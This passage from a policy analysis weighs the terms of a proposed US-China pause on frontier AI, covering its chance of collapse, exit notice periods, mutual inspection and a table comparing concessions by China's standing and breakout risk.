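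According to Friedman, Plan A estimates a roughly 48 per cent chance that the agreement it proposes would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk were the same every year, it would be about 6 per cent a year, or 28 per cent over a five-year pause. Failure is likely enough that negotiators should plan for it in detail.

*Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that a government might trigger Plan A's destruction of data centres for reasons unrelated to AI safety. China might decide that it would suffer less than America from the loss of everyone's chips, or an unstable American president might trigger it in a quarrel over something else. A planned exit would be less dramatic. Chip shipments would stop on the day a country gave notice, but inspectors would stay until the notice period ended, to prevent either side from starting early. Finke's four months would be a short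 notice period, since nearly three quarters of the 86 international agreements in one study had longer ones.

### Buying standing without shifting capability

The table compares the terms by what they do for China's standing and by how much they would help China in a breakout.

| Term | Standing for China | Help with a breakout | Could Washington withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint definition of dangers | Co-author of the rules | None | At once |
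| Equal rules and audits | Proof that the rules bind the leading country | None | Quickly, unless Congress has made them law |
| Inspection of both sides | The right to inspect the dominant power | Some, if inspectors learn American methods | Yes, but not what inspectors have learned |
| Common ceiling | Formal equality | Depends on its height and on China's access to chips | At once, though machines it has dismantled would take time to replace |
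| Relief from chip controls | Little, if the conditions are humiliating | A lot, unless the chips are of little use for training | Future shipments only |
| Shared benefits | A partner, or a recipient of aid | A little, through copying | At once |
| Joint leadership | Public equality with the United States | None | At once, but as a public insult |
| Fixed term and exit | Any lower rank is temporary | None until the term ends | Only by breaking the agreement |

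The joint definition, the audits, joint leadership and the fixed term all raise China's standing without bringing a breakout closer. Washington could offer all four before selling China any more chips. If Beijing turned them down and asked only for hardware, that would help show what it wanted.

But an American president who treated China as an equal would lower America's own rank, because rank is relative. Voters and members of Congress might mind that more than the loss of chips. Small courtesies are easier, though in September China, not the United States, offered one by accepting Trump's term "super intelligence".

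China might also reasonably see little real equality in these terms, since it would share the chair but have two units of computing power against ten. A package that included the ceiling of five and chips suited to running finished models would better address that objection, but it would cost American companies much more. That cost might be justified for a pause that both sides could police, but not for one that either could escape in six months.
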